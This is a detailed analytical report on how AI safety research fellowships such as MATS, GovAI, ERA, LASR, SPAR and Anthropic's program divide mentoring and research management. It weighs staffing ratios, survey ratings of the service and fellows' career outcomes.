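Bartsch found research management more helpful in the extension, largely because mentors were less involved. A fellow who makes a mistake in the main program will usually see the mentor within a week. If mentor meetings become monthly in the extension, the fellow could spend three or four weeks on the same mistake. A weekly meeting with a research manager may then be the only time the fellow regularly has to explain the work to anyone.

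Conference deadlines also came early: NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, closed submissions on May 22, just over seven weeks after the extension began. Fellows tended to focus on their immediate task and needed more help with planning. Someone absorbed in experiments can easily leave one week for a draft that needs three. A research manager can help by asking when the last experiment has to finish, even without fully understanding the experiment.

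Fellows said their managers also gave them emotional support, kept them accountable and helped them get more out of their mentors. On research, they valued help setting priorities and refining technical ideas. Not everyone needed this, and some fellows worked almost entirely on their own.

The study doesn't include ratings that would let us compare the two phases, so the finding is based on the impressions of fellows and staff. MATS staff, including people who have worked as research managers, wrote the study. Even if mentors had stayed just as involved, managers might have been more useful in the extension because fellows had papers to finish and jobs to find, and a generalist can help a lot with both.

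According to the Anthropic stream's entry in MATS's autumn 2026 listing, its fellows frequently receive continued mentorship after the main program, usually leading to a first-author or co-first-author paper. Their research managers may have less lost mentorship to make up for than those in a stream where the mentor has moved on to the next group of fellows.

Managers were less able to replace a mentor's technical advice. Fellows wanted better resources on storing experimental results, managing software shared by a team, and using reinforcement learning to train language models.

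Research managers can also help too much. The extension is supposed to prepare fellows to work without MATS, and a fellow whose manager plans every week may finish the paper without learning how to plan the next one. A sensible manager might set the milestones for the first paper with the fellow, then let the fellow propose them for the next.

### Isolation and drift

Some fellows missed the energy of the main program and felt isolated. About 45% of extension fellows worked remotely, mostly for visa or personal reasons, and a similar share were based at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office. Bartsch found that only 58% of those who signed up for the London office used it regularly, while 25% came less often and 17% hardly came at all.

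Former fellows advised their successors to seek people out, even if it meant "awkwardly walking up to them," and to spend some time in London or Berkeley if they were otherwise working remotely. This is good advice, but it is less useful to fellows who have children, can't afford the trip, or can't get a visa for the UK or the US.

MATS proposed giving the junior fellows who didn't know how to use a research manager a clear overview of the service, with examples of how others had used it. The examples seem especially useful, because a newcomer may not realize that a manager will read a draft or help them prepare for a difficult meeting. MATS also wanted managers to be more directive with fellows who needed it.

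MATS also proposed events at the start and end of the extension, regular exchanges of research progress across the cohort, and optional milestones tied to conference deadlines. These would give isolated fellows a reason to talk to one another, but MATS had to be careful about adding commitments because fellows liked having fewer of them. An update every two weeks would probably be enough to show when someone had stopped making progress, without taking much of everyone else's time.

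In July 2026, MATS advertised for two program managers to put several of these proposals into practice under the Extension Lead. They would run milestones and workshops, maintain a handbook, help fellows start and finish the extension, and track what happened to them afterward. MATS wanted someone who notices "what's about to fall through the cracks," the same phrase fellows had used in feedback two years earlier.

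The community manager's job in London also includes events for remote fellows and support for those about to leave, according to *Community Manager, London*. MATS advertised this post in April 2026, two years after the extension in which fellows had reported feeling isolated. The job notices show that MATS has assigned people to these problems, but not whether fellows are less lonely or less likely to drift.

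Program managers also help research managers hand fellows over to one another, since fellows may change cities for the extension. Most MATS fellows spend the main program in Berkeley, but by one fellow's estimate, roughly 60% of the early 2026 cohort went to London for the extension. Many of those who move probably get a new research manager just as their mentor becomes harder to reach.

The new manager can learn where the project stands from written notes, but personal matters are harder to hand over. A fellow who told one manager about a panic attack hasn't agreed to share it with another. The old manager could ask what the fellow wants passed on, or the three of them could meet before the move. Otherwise the new manager may need weeks to learn that this fellow says everything is fine when it isn't.

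### From the extension to a job

At the end of the 2024 extension, fellows rated their certainty about their career plans at a median of 6.5 out of 10. About half were fairly confident. At least 60% worried about whether they had enough technical experience, and some pointed to job postings that required three to five years in software or machine learning. A similar share worried about the shortage of jobs. Between 30% and 50% mentioned visas, location or unstable funding, and a few were considering joining MATS again as their best realistic option.

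Research managers sometimes encouraged fellows to plan ahead, but Bartsch reports that MATS had no deliberate process for this. MATS saw the three fellows' unemployment as a partial failure of how it prepared people to leave. The common problems were having no backup plan, moving from a supervised program to an industry job, and lacking the skills or research experience employers wanted.

MATS proposed regular career coaching throughout the extension, help with applications, and early attention to fellows with visa problems, technical gaps or few plans. Starting early matters because fellows are also busy with papers. A fellow in 2024 who waited until after the NeurIPS deadline to look for a job had nine weeks left in the program. Applications, preparation and several rounds of interviews could easily take that long.

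A 6- or 12-month extension gives fellows more time. *MATS 9 retrospective and advice* describes it as the perfect time to look for a job and says MATS is happy for fellows to leave early for full-time work. It roughly estimates that 10 to 15% of the cohort received job offers during the main program or shortly afterward. It also suggests that MATS designed the extension so that fellows wouldn't have to take the first well-paid job advancing AI capabilities to pay the rent.

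This is a good reason to fund the extension, but a comfortable stipend also makes it easier to put off looking for work. A fellow could reach the tenth month with a good paper and no job applications. When the extension starts, a research manager could agree with the fellow on a date to begin applying. That would help a fellow who procrastinates more than a general offer of career coaching would.

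Coaching can help fellows find suitable jobs and present themselves better, but it can't do much to increase the number of jobs. If two former fellows apply for the same position, helping one of them with interviews may only change which one gets it. MATS attributed some of the unemployment in 2024 to a shortage of positions. Fellows who need more experience may benefit from a longer stay, and Kidd, writing on behalf of MATS, has described plans for a residency of one to two years.

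### How much of the success is due to the extension?

The 36 fellows in the 2024 extension had mentors who vouched for them, and many had also persuaded a funder to pay for their research. They would probably have published more and found work more easily than the rest of their cohort even without an extension. The study doesn't report what happened to the 14 other applicants or the 13 fellows who didn't apply. Those groups would be an imperfect comparison anyway, since some of them may have stayed out because they already had good jobs.

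*C8 — Where do MATS alumni go?* (2026), another page of the unsigned analysis that tested research plan scores, makes a rough comparison using a third-quarter 2025 survey of current and former fellows. Among respondents from the sixth and seventh cohorts, 25 of the 32 who had joined an extension (78%) reported a publication, compared with 14 of the 21 who had not (67%). For papers at leading conferences, the shares were 38% and 33%.

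Chance or MATS's selection of stronger fellows could easily produce differences of this size. Some of the seventh cohort had probably not finished their extensions when they answered. The page also reports that all four respondents from the spring 2024 extension worked at frontier labs, which is hard to believe given how little success Bartsch's study found there. Its other figures may contain similar errors, so this survey adds little evidence either way.

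The extension also adds time, about 16 weeks in 2024 after a ten-week main program. Almost any researcher would be more likely to finish a paper with more than twice as long to work on it. The fellows' description of how far they were from publishing in March is good evidence that they needed more time, but much weaker evidence that they needed a research manager, an office or a cohort during it.

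The 2024 results are difficult to apply to the current program because many of those fellows had their own grants and could have continued their research without MATS. For them, the extension mainly added staff, office space, peers and some continued access to their mentors. Fellows today also get a stipend, housing and compute. According to MATS's July notice, extension fellows typically finish with at least one paper at a major machine learning conference. That would be better than in 2024, but current fellows also have more time and more money from MATS.

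Splitting nine months into a three-month main program and an extension lets mentors promise weekly meetings for three months without committing to all nine, which is valuable when mentors are hard to recruit. The split also gives the program a chance to stop funding projects that aren't working, although MATS uses this chance less now that it accepts about four in five of the fellows who apply for an extension.

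## How do other programs divide the same work?

Several other programs give each fellow a mentor for the research and a research manager for most other things. GovAI does this in London and Washington, ERA in Cambridge, and Pivotal Research in London. So does Constellation, a center for AI safety researchers in Berkeley. Fellows in its Astra program have weekly meetings with a senior expert and with a research manager, according to *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*.

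Some programs combine the two jobs or largely do without one of them. LASR Labs, short for London AI Safety Research, puts fellows in teams of three or four that share a supervisor. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, runs remotely and has more than 400 part-time fellows at once. Its mentors choose their fellows and spend 2 to 10 hours a week supervising, according to SPAR's *Work with promising talent to advance your research agenda*. At AI Safety Camp, which is also online, people with research ideas recruit and lead their own teams. The AI company Anthropic runs a fellowship in which its own researchers are the mentors.

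| Program | Length | Mentor contact | Research manager? | Fellows per manager | Full or part time | Teams or individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10–12 weeks, plus extension | At least 1 hour a week | Yes | About 6, by one manager's estimate | Full | Both |
| GovAI, London | 3 months | A supervisor each; hours not given | Yes, weekly | 10–15 | Full | Individuals |
| GovAI, Washington | 3 months | A supervisor each; hours not given | Yes, weekly | About 10 | Full | Individuals |
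| ERA | 10 weeks, plus 6 months or more for some | A mentor each; hours not given | Yes | 5–8 for part-time managers, up to 15 for others | Probably full | Mostly individuals |
| Pivotal Research | 9 weeks, plus up to 6 months for some | Weekly, one-to-one | Yes, weekly | 8–14 | Full | Both |
| Astra (Constellation) | September to February | Weekly | Yes, weekly | Not given | Full | Not given |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | One supervisor per team; hours not given | Staff support, no separate role described | Not given | Full | Teams of 3–4 |
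| SPAR | 3 months | 2–10 hours a week, shared among a mentor's fellows | Advertised in 2026 | Probably 200 or more | Part, 5–20 hours a week | Mentor decides |
| AI Safety Camp | 3 months | Lead works on the project at least 10 hours a week | None described | None | Part, 10 hours a week | Teams |
| Anthropic | 4 months | Direct, schedule not given | A program lead manages some fellows | Not given | Full | Not given |

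### How many fellows does a manager have?

A GovAI manager in London meets 10 to 15 fellows every week. Each cohort there has 40 to 50 people, so it needs three to five managers. In Washington, a manager has around 10 fellows from a cohort of about 20, according to GovAI's *DC Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*.

Three spring 2026 listings on the Effective Altruism website give numbers for other programs but don't name the employers. *Research Manager, AI Governance* is for a part-time job in London managing 8 to 14 fellows. The employer is almost certainly Pivotal Research, which was hiring research managers in AI safety and biodefense at the time. *Biosecurity Research Manager* has the same deadline and nearly the same wording, but the job involves managing 8 to 12 fellows. Pivotal's cohorts have about 25 people, so two or three such managers would be enough.

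The third listing, Effective Altruism's *AI Research Managers, Technical, Governance, or Technical AI Governance*, offers part-time work in Cambridge or remotely, overseeing five to eight projects for about 5 to 20 hours a week. The program is very probably ERA, which is based in Cambridge. ERA's earlier notice, *AI Research Managers* (2025), covered the same three subject areas and also offered part-time and remote contracts. It allowed up to 15 projects per manager, in a cohort with more than 30.

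Managers at GovAI and Pivotal typically have about twice as many fellows as the six Daniel Filan suggested for MATS, though some MATS managers may have had as many as 16.

ERA has published the best figures for how long this work takes. In 2023, its managers spent at least an hour a week meeting with each fellow and half an hour preparing. Commenting on drafts, discussing careers and ideas, chatting around the office and answering Slack messages could add up to three hours per fellow. At those rates, 15 fellows would need between 22.5 and 67.5 hours a week. A manager could handle that many only if most of them wanted little beyond the weekly meeting.

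The part-time job also seems to allow too few hours. Five fellows would need seven and a half hours a week at ERA's minimum, so a manager on a five-hour contract would have to meet them less often or take fewer projects. However, the listing describes the scope as adjustable, and Effective Altruism labels the listing's text as AI-generated, so the exact range may not mean much.

GovAI managers can take on more fellows partly because supervisors are primarily responsible for feedback on the fellows' work. Managers help with goals, timelines and the job search, though GovAI also expects them to comment on finished work. GovAI prefers research experience for the London manager job but doesn't require it.

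Managers at GovAI also grade applications, interview candidates, recruit supervisors, and run seminars and question sessions. GovAI receives nearly 20,000 applications a year for around 100 places, so selection alone is a large job. At ERA's minimum of 1.5 hours per fellow each week, a manager with 12 fellows would spend 18 hours a week on them, leaving about half the week for other work.

At Constellation, a talent mobilization team, rather than the research manager, helps fellows find full-time jobs. Constellation's *Talent Mobilization Program Manager* describes the team as working closely with the research managers. A specialist who talks to employers all year will probably know of more openings than a manager following a dozen projects. But the fellow has to explain their situation to one more person, and the specialist may not know which parts of a joint paper were the fellow's work.

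### Who finds the mentor?

ERA admits fellows before finding mentors for them, according to ERA's *About the Fellowship*. Managers help match fellows with mentors and develop each fellow's project. This suits someone with a good idea of their own, because they don't have to find a mentor who already wants to supervise it.

ERA also gives the manager a lot to do before fellows arrive. In 2023, managers spent two to five hours per fellow in meetings and reading to clarify how the research might reduce risk, and finding a mentor took additional time. Some fellows that year complained about the improvised way ERA approached possible mentors.

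Pivotal Research switched to the opposite order in 2025. Its *Applications Open* announced a "mentor-first" model, in which applicants see the available mentors before they apply. Pivotal now advises applicants that a strong match with a specific mentor can matter more than their overall background. Its managers no longer have to find mentors for people they have already admitted, but applicants whose ideas interest none of the listed mentors are less likely to get in.

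### A published method for managing fellows

After ERA's 2023 fellowship, Tilman Räuker and Gideon Futerman of ERA wrote a guide to managing research fellows. It combines standard management advice with what ERA's managers learned that year.

They suggest that the manager and fellow scope a project by settling six things: who will take part, what would count as success, the deadline, where the fellow can get help when stuck, why the work is worth doing, and how to do it.

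The manager also helps the fellow write down the project's theory of change. ERA's managers found this useful when a project changed direction, because they and the fellow could go back to the written version, see which assumption had failed, and start again from there.

After that, the manager and fellow meet at the same time each week. They discuss how the fellow is doing, what obstacles they face, what happened to last week's task, and what to do next. The manager prepares an agenda, leads the meeting and takes notes, and the two agree on the next goals. Räuker and Futerman advise against raising new topics on the spot, because the fellow won't have had time to think about them. Their sample agenda for week two still leaves room for whatever the fellow wants to discuss.

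Setting weekly goals helped fellows notice when they were being too optimistic. One example in the guide is a fellow who plans to use a software library's existing implementation, which turns out not to exist. If that fellow has to report back in a week, they lose a few days, but they could lose much more if their next deadline is the final paper.

The guide's general advice also includes the claim that managers "usually lack domain-specific knowledge." Räuker and Futerman are more cautious when summarizing ERA's experience, writing that managers sometimes lacked such expertise, but they don't count how many did. ERA first called the job "Cause Area Lead," so it probably attracted people who knew the subject. ERA's 2025 notice required a strong background in AI safety and governance and a deep understanding of the research being done.

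The claim makes more sense if it refers to the narrow topic of each project. A manager who knows AI governance well may have one fellow working on export controls, another on liability law, and a third on how to verify what a data center is running. No one could be an expert on 15 projects like these. ERA's managers handled this by starting from the fellow's own proposal, asking open-ended questions, and introducing the fellow to people who knew more. This can work well if the fellow knows enough to answer the questions. A beginner may answer them confidently but wrongly, and then the manager has to recognize that the question needs an expert.

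### What fellows told the programs

Most of ERA's 2023 fellows answered its anonymous survey about research management. Respondents rated it highly overall, but Räuker and Futerman don't give scores or say how many people held each opinion. They also warn that the fellows who didn't answer may have been more critical.

Fellows often said that much of a manager's value came from being proactive and available. They liked having several managers in the office to ask for advice, and some thought informal conversations about the field were the most valuable part. Managers also reassured fellows who doubted that they belonged in the program. This reassurance was convincing because the managers had helped select the fellows and knew how rigorous the process was.

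The complaints were more varied. Some fellows thought the managers were too junior, though Räuker and Futerman doubted that more senior people would have wanted the job. One fellow felt that their manager wasn't invested in the project, and another noticed that they and their manager disagreed about how ambitious the project should be. Fellows wanted more help setting realistic goals, and some wanted more unstructured time in their weekly meetings. Some proposed that the fellow, mentor and manager meet more often as a group. This would have helped when the three had different expectations, but it would also have taken up the mentor's time, which the manager is supposed to save.

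Other programs publish ratings only for the fellowship as a whole. Pivotal's fellows gave it 8.8 out of 10 for quality and 9.1 for how likely they were to recommend it. Its net promoter score was 64, meaning the share of fellows who answered 9 or 10 to the second question was 64 percentage points higher than the share who answered 6 or below. Pivotal cautions that satisfaction scores are easy to game and don't measure research impact.

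GovAI reports that around 90% of its fellows are very likely to recommend the fellowship, and that former fellows think it increased their impact on AI governance by around 40%. Fellows may have based these ratings on their supervisors, their managers, the other fellows, or the job they got afterward, so the ratings can't be used to compare GovAI's managers, who have up to 15 fellows each, with Pivotal's.

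### The manager who also gives research feedback

CBAI, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative in Massachusetts, wants its managers to be more involved in the research. According to its *Research Manager, AI Safety* (2026), they help fellows debug their research, organize the literature, collect and analyze data, and design experiments and statistical tests. They also set clear objectives with each mentor and may become co-authors. In the listing that is probably Pivotal's, the manager's duties include giving feedback on drafts, methods and project direction. ERA has told applicants that they might mentor some fellows directly.

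This arrangement helps a fellow who gets stuck two days after seeing the mentor. A manager who can read the code or question the choice of test may save the fellow most of a week. The arrangement would also have helped the MATS extension fellows who had to learn methods by trial and error.

However, programs then need managers who can do research and are willing to spend much of their time on other people's. CBAI has tried to attract more candidates by also hiring part-time. Its *Research Manager, AIxBio (Part-time)* role, for a fellowship on AI and biosecurity, is aimed at researchers and postdocs who want to keep their other commitments. These managers bring current knowledge of the subject, but like mentors, they have to divide their time between the fellowship and other work.

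Detailed feedback also limits how many fellows a manager can take. An extra hour a week reading code for each of 12 fellows would add 12 hours to the 18 that ERA's minimum already requires. CBAI doesn't give the number of fellows per manager in its notice.

A fellow may also get conflicting advice. If the manager suggests a larger dataset and the mentor thinks the whole comparison is flawed, the fellow could spend a week collecting data for an experiment the mentor is about to cancel. Managers can avoid most of these conflicts by checking larger changes with the mentor first.

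Co-authorship makes it harder for a manager to be impartial, because the manager loses a paper if the fellow abandons the project, even when abandoning it is the right decision. But co-authorship also rewards managers who might otherwise leave for research, and a manager who has done a substantial part of the work deserves the credit.

### The team that shares a supervisor

In LASR's first week, called week 0, fellows study and criticize a handful of possible projects. They then state their preferences, and LASR assigns them to teams. Each team has a supervisor from an organization such as Google DeepMind or the UK AI Security Institute, and has 12 weeks to write and submit a paper. LASR's staff provide coaching and help with productivity, and fellows are also accountable to their teammates.

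As with Nanda's pairs at MATS, the supervisor can spend a whole meeting on one paper. The team also gets much more done between meetings. Four people working for 12 weeks put 48 weeks of labor into a paper, more than a MATS fellow working alone could put in during a 12-week main program and a 6-month extension. This may be why LASR can expect a submitted paper at the end of 13 weeks, when many MATS fellows need an extension to finish theirs.

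LASR teams had three papers in the main conference at NeurIPS 2025, including one selected for a talk, though LASR doesn't say how many teams produced them. LASR also reports that 90% of its former fellows have gone on to work in AI safety or security. It recruits people with strong quantitative skills who want to join technical safety teams within a year, so many of its fellows might have done well in another program.

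When three or four fellows share a project, they have less choice and the program covers fewer questions. A cohort of 24 would produce six to eight papers instead of up to 24, and a bad choice of project would waste the whole team's time. Some fellows will end up on their second or third choice. Employers may also find it hard to tell who had the ideas and who ran the experiments, so the supervisor's reference matters more.

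Teammates can do some of a manager's work, since they will notice if someone stops making progress. They are less help when the problem is the team itself. If one member does half as much work as the others, somebody outside the team will probably have to raise it, and a supervisor who sees them briefly each week may not know it is happening.

### The project lead as mentor and manager

At AI Safety Camp, a project lead proposes the research, chooses the team and guides the work. Leads must spend at least ten hours a week on the camp and take an active part in the project. Team members also work ten hours a week and join weekly meetings, according to AI Safety Camp's *11th edition*. That camp ran from January to April 2026 with 27 public projects.

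The camp avoids the shortage of senior mentors by accepting less experienced ones. Research project leads can qualify with one year of a PhD or by having completed a program such as MATS or an earlier camp. Someone who finished a fellowship last year can therefore supervise newcomers this year and gain the supervisory experience that employers struggle to find.

A lead who works on the project every week already knows why last week's experiment failed without needing a written report, and can change the schedule and the research plan in the same conversation.

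A team member who thinks the lead's idea is bad, or finds the lead hard to work with, has no separate manager to tell. The lead may also be too attached to the idea, and too new to the field, to see its flaws. The camp's organizers deal with this mainly before the project starts. They comment on each proposal, offer every applicant who meets the deadline at least one call, and judge the revised plan instead of the first draft. This should catch an unworkable plan, but it can't do much if the lead loses interest partway through the project.

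SPAR also lets mentors propose the project and choose the team, and it accepts mentors with about as much experience as a late-stage PhD student or a former MATS fellow. It has over 400 fellows and 130 mentors, or about three fellows per mentor. A mentor who offers the minimum of two hours a week would have 40 minutes for each fellow if they met separately.

SPAR's staff have relied on written reports to keep track of this many people. SPAR's *Mentor* (2025) lists a mandatory midterm report and a final one. Reports take much less staff time than meetings, but a fellow whose mentor stops replying in week three may not get help until the middle of the program unless they ask.

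SPAR recently began adding research management. In autumn 2025 it sought a part-time contractor whose duties included meeting fellows individually to collect feedback and suggest opportunities, according to SPAR's *Contractor, Supervised Program for Alignment Research*. In 2026 Kairos, the nonprofit that runs SPAR, advertised for a research manager. Kairos' *SPAR Research Manager* describes someone who checks in regularly with mentors, helps scope projects, has brief individual chats with fellows, and follows up when midterm feedback reveals a problem.

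This is much less support than a manager provides at MATS or GovAI. A single 20-minute chat with each of 400 fellows would take 133 hours, or about ten hours a week for the whole program. Weekly meetings would require many more staff. Even at 15 fellows per manager, SPAR would need 27 managers. Kairos acknowledges in *Head of SPAR* that SPAR has outgrown the staff time available, and lists "higher-touch research management" among the changes it is considering. It expects the new head to manage at least two people within a year, but with two, each would still have about 200 fellows.

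With so few managers, SPAR would probably do best to concentrate on the projects in trouble. It could find many of these projects well before the midterm report by having fellows fill out a short form in week two on whether they have met their mentor and know what to do next.

### The laboratory that supervises its own fellows

Anthropic announced its fellowship as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, starting in March 2025. The program now lasts four months, and more than 200 fellows have taken part. Anthropic's researchers pitch ideas, and fellows choose a project and shape it with their mentor. Possible mentors include Ethan Perez, whose MATS fellows were the first to have research managers.

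The main advantage is that mentors can treat supervision as part of their job, because the projects follow their employer's research priorities. In 2025, Anthropic reported that the fellowship and similar programs had recently led to a majority of its alignment science team's papers and new hires. These results give the company good reason to let its researchers spend time mentoring.

Direct supervision hasn't removed the need for other staff. In 2025, Anthropic advertised for a program lead to match fellows with projects and mentors, coach them through problems with collaborators, and manage some of them directly when needed. Constellation handles applications and interviews and runs the fellows' workspace in Berkeley, so Anthropic has outsourced part of the work that MATS does itself.

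Anthropic reports that more than 65% of all its fellows have published work from the program, and more than 35% from past cohorts have joined the company. In an earlier notice, it said that over 80% of fellows produced papers and over 40% received full-time offers. Results may have declined as the program grew, but the two sets of figures also measure different things. Fellows can write a paper without publishing it, or turn down an offer, and some of the 200 fellows may have started too recently to have published.

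Anthropic fellows who want to study something outside the company's priorities have to do it elsewhere. Even though they are at Anthropic, they mainly use openly available models and public interfaces instead of the company's internal systems.

A fellow at Anthropic may also find it harder to admit a problem. The mentor gives references, as at MATS, but may also influence whether the company hires the fellow. The program lead, whom the fellow might otherwise confide in, works there too. A fellow who has wasted two weeks should still tell the mentor, who can probably help more than anyone else. The program could make it easier to admit problems by offering fellows someone to talk to who has no part in hiring, perhaps at Constellation.

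## What do fellows and mentors report, and how far can the reports be trusted?

The most detailed published evidence on research management comes from the surveys MATS gave at the end of its winter 2023–24 main program (January 8 to March 15, 2024). Of the 63 fellows, 56 answered. Mentors said research management was worth $5,900 to them on average and $88,000 in total, which implies that about 15 mentors answered the questions on it.

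The table sets their answers beside those MATS had collected about Scholar Support, its optional coaching service, in the summer of 2023.

| | Scholar Support: fellows, summer 2023 | Research management: fellows, winter 2023–24 | Research management: mentors, winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People answering | About 30 | 56 | About 15 |
| Likelihood of recommending it (average) | 7.9/10 | 7.9/10 | 7.7/10 |
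| Net promoter score | +28 | +23 | +7 |
| Productive hours gained (median) | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Productive hours gained (average) | 22 | 21 | 8.9 |
| Productive hours gained (total) | 658 | 1,200 | 130 |
| Extra work accomplished (median) | Not reported | 10% | 10% |
| Extra work accomplished (average) | Not reported | 14% | 12% |
| Grant equivalent (median) | $750 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Grant equivalent (average) | $3,705 | $1,711 | $5,900 |

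For the grant equivalent, MATS asked fellows to say, with hindsight, how large a grant would have left them equally happy if they had received it instead of all their meetings with a research manager. The answers totaled $95,810 and averaged $1,711, so all 56 fellows answered, including the few who had never met a research manager.

### What fellows said

The median MATS fellow rated research management 8 out of 10 but called it a small portion of the program's value. Mentorship also had a median rating of 8 out of 10, but the median fellow called it a significant portion of the value. A high rating therefore shows that fellows were satisfied with a service, but it is very weak evidence of how much the service mattered to them.

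One fellow said their manager was excellent at keeping them on track and wished they had had one during their PhD, but still rated research management as a small portion of the value. Another rated it as a significant portion and said their manager had resolved major problems within the group and helped shape their career. The experienced researcher who worked alone chose "little or no value added."

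Half of the fellows gained ten productive hours or fewer, so the other half must have averaged at least 33 hours each to reach a total of 1,200. Coaching hours under Scholar Support were similarly concentrated, with ten fellows accounting for half of them. Such services seem to help most fellows modestly and a minority a lot.

### What mentors said

With so few mentors, a net promoter score of +7 means only one more mentor gave a 9 or 10 than gave a 6 or below. If one mentor had answered 8 instead of 9, the score would have been zero. Among the fellows, the difference was 13 people.

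MATS also asked mentors to compare the value of the time they spent with their research manager with that of whatever else they would have done with it. A 5 meant the two were about equally valuable, and a 10 meant the time with the manager was at least ten times as valuable. The average was 7.3, which could mean anything from about three to about five times as valuable, depending on how mentors interpreted the unlabeled part of the scale between 5 and 10.

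Mentors' answers about the future are easier to interpret. Every mentor who responded wanted to keep working with a research manager, and all but one wanted the same person. That one had heard that managers' working styles differed and wanted to try another. Only one mentor was dissatisfied with how much time the manager had spent on their stream, and that mentor wanted more. Since mentors didn't pay for the service, these answers show only that they found it worth the trouble of dealing with the manager.

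Some of the improvements they described were small. One mentor said fellows sometimes arrived with a sensible plan for the rest of the program and knew when MATS's deadlines were. Another learned how a fellow felt about the project's direction, but thought they would probably have chosen the same direction eventually.

Mentors had complaints too. Besides the 40% who suggested that their manager could have more research experience, Rocket and colleagues quote one mentor who wished the manager had asked more often for their opinion of the fellow. Another had to contact other staff about the extension because the manager couldn't answer the fellow's questions. Nearly all of these mentors wanted to keep their manager, so they presumably found the manager useful despite seeing the lack of research experience as a weakness.

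### Could the mentor have done it instead?

A fellow who gained ten hours from a research manager might still have been better off with ten more meetings with their mentor. MATS therefore also asked fellows how much of the value of research management their mentor could have provided, given the same amount of extra time, and whether their mentor would have been willing to spend that time if asked.

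Only four fellows (7%) thought both that their mentor would have given them better support and that the mentor would probably or certainly have made the time. This is good news for research management, although the fellows counted in its favor include any who thought their mentor would have been much better at the job but too busy to do it. Counting them that way is reasonable if mentors' time is fixed, but it means the 7% doesn't measure how many fellows would have preferred more of their mentor's time.

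Fellows were also guessing about what their mentors would have agreed to. Of the 14 mentors who seem to have answered, eight (57%) said they would probably not have spent the time, five (36%) said they probably would have, and one (7%) said they almost certainly would have. All of them thought they could have provided some of the value.

So research management probably gave fellows extra help in streams where the mentor wouldn't have made time to provide it, and mainly saved the mentor some work in the others.

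We can check this against the hours mentors reported gaining. There were about three fellows per mentor that winter. If each fellow had needed an extra half hour a week for ten weeks, a willing mentor would have spent about 15 extra hours, and six willing mentors would have spent 90. The mentors reported a total gain of 130 hours, which is close enough to make both sets of answers more believable.

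Fellows had given similar answers about Scholar Support the summer before. Of those who had used it, 35% thought their mentor could have provided little or none of its value, 50% some of it, and 15% nearly all of it. When asked whether their mentor would have given them more time, 55% said probably or definitely not.

Some of the value can't come from a mentor, however much time the mentor gives. One winter fellow appreciated having an "orthogonal perspective" from someone who was not their mentor.

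The questions don't cover the other people a fellow could have turned to. Without a research manager, a fellow who needed to talk through a plan could have asked a teammate, someone at lunch, or the community manager. Fellows rated their peers highly, and peers might have provided some of the hours that fellows credited to research management. MATS could check this by asking fellows whom they would have gone to instead.

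### Was it better than Scholar Support?

The survey results don't show that fellows gained more from research management than from the coaching it replaced. The average rating was the same, and the difference in net promoter scores, +23 against +28, comes to about three people in a group of 56. The median gain was eight hours in the eight-week summer program and ten hours in the ten-week program, or an hour a week in both.

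The respondents differed, though. MATS asked about Scholar Support only among fellows who had attended at least one session, and about 30 of those 49 answered the question on productive hours. All 49 had chosen to book a session, and those who found it useful may have been more likely to answer. Research management was the default, and its respondents include fellows who would never have booked a coach and a few who never saw a manager. An equally good result from that group is somewhat more impressive.

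Across the whole summer cohort, Scholar Support added about 11 hours per fellow if those who didn't answer gained nothing, and about 18 if all 49 users gained the average of 22 hours. The figure for research management is 19 to 21 hours, but that program was two weeks longer, so research management may have done a little better than Scholar Support or no better.

Research management and Scholar Support differ most clearly in how much they helped mentors. Scholar Support coaches usually didn't meet mentors, so they probably didn't save them much time except by making fellows better prepared. Research management saved about 15 mentors a reported 130 hours in total, and those mentors valued the service at $88,000, almost as much as the fellows' total. If the reports are even roughly right, the best argument for MATS's change of model is that it helped mentors without making the service worse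 for fellows.

### Later figures

MATS has since quoted a higher percentage. In its recruiting post for research managers, Daniel Filan wrote that fellows on average estimate they get 18% more done because of research management. He added that it was "plausible but not obvious" that such numbers could be taken at face value.

His caution is sensible. The 18% is an average, so the right comparison is the winter average of 14%, not the median of 10%, and a few people could have caused an increase that small. In a group of 56, the average would rise from 14% to 18% if two or three fellows answered 100% instead of zero. The MATS post gives neither the number of fellows nor the median. The average alone can't show that research managers improved, though they may well have, since MATS had begun to hire people with more research experience.

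In a comment on the same post, a fellow whose manager had been Jeffrey Heninger estimated the improvement in their research productivity and future outcomes at more than 100%. The fellow could easily imagine having been much more miserable, and much less productive for long periods, without a manager. They had done a few research projects before MATS, so they had more to compare the experience with than a complete beginner would. But people who gained nothing rarely comment on a job advertisement to say so, and the post had named the manager.

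MATS doesn't appear to have published ratings of research management from 2025 or 2026. The nearest thing is a survey about what had made MATS useful, which 123 current and former fellows answered in the third quarter of 2025. According to the unsigned analysis of MATS data, 32 people credited improved research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections, and 21 a reference from their mentor. Only 13 credited one-to-one support from MATS's team.

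This fits the winter fellows' view of research management as a small portion of the value. Many respondents probably skipped the question, since even the most popular answer got just 32 votes, so the result doesn't show that only one in ten fellows benefited. "Support from MATS's team" covers coaches and community managers as well as research managers, and some respondents took part before research management existed. People also remember what got them a job, so a manager who helped a fellow finish the paper that strengthened their résumé may get no credit two years later.

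The analysis concludes that fellows named skill development less often than connections and credentials, although skill development tops the analysis's own list. It warns that the survey was voluntary and that most respondents were engaged and successful former fellows.

### Do the answers agree with one another?

Fellows' answers about accomplishments and productive hours are far apart, although Rocket and colleagues describe the two questions as functionally similar. Ten weeks of full-time work is about 400 hours, so ten more productive hours is a gain of 2.5%, while accomplishing 10% more would take the equivalent of 40 extra hours. The gap narrows if fellows counted only their most focused hours, but the answers would match only if they had no more than 100 such hours in the whole program.

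Fellows may have meant that they spent their time on better things, in which case the larger figure could be right. The median answer to both questions was ten, which is also a number people write down when they have only a rough idea.

The mentors' answers are easier to reconcile. A gain of four hours is 10% of 40 hours, which is a plausible amount of time for a mentor to spend on MATS over ten weeks. The mentors were probably thinking of their mentoring rather than their whole job.

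The reported hours gained are also ambiguous, because fellows weren't told to subtract the time they spent on research management. A careful respondent would have done so anyway. A half-hour meeting every week takes five hours over the program, not counting preparation. If fellows didn't subtract that time, the median fellow's net gain was only five hours.

The dollar figures are even harder to interpret. Fellows who reported a gain in productive hours valued each of those hours at an average of $160, although their stipend was $30 an hour. Mentors valued theirs at $690. Some of the difference between the groups comes from mentors' higher pay. The figures also include benefits other than extra hours, such as reassurance or career advice, since a few people reported no extra hours and still gave a positive grant equivalent. Even so, most fellows would probably not have paid five hours' wages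 for one more hour of work.

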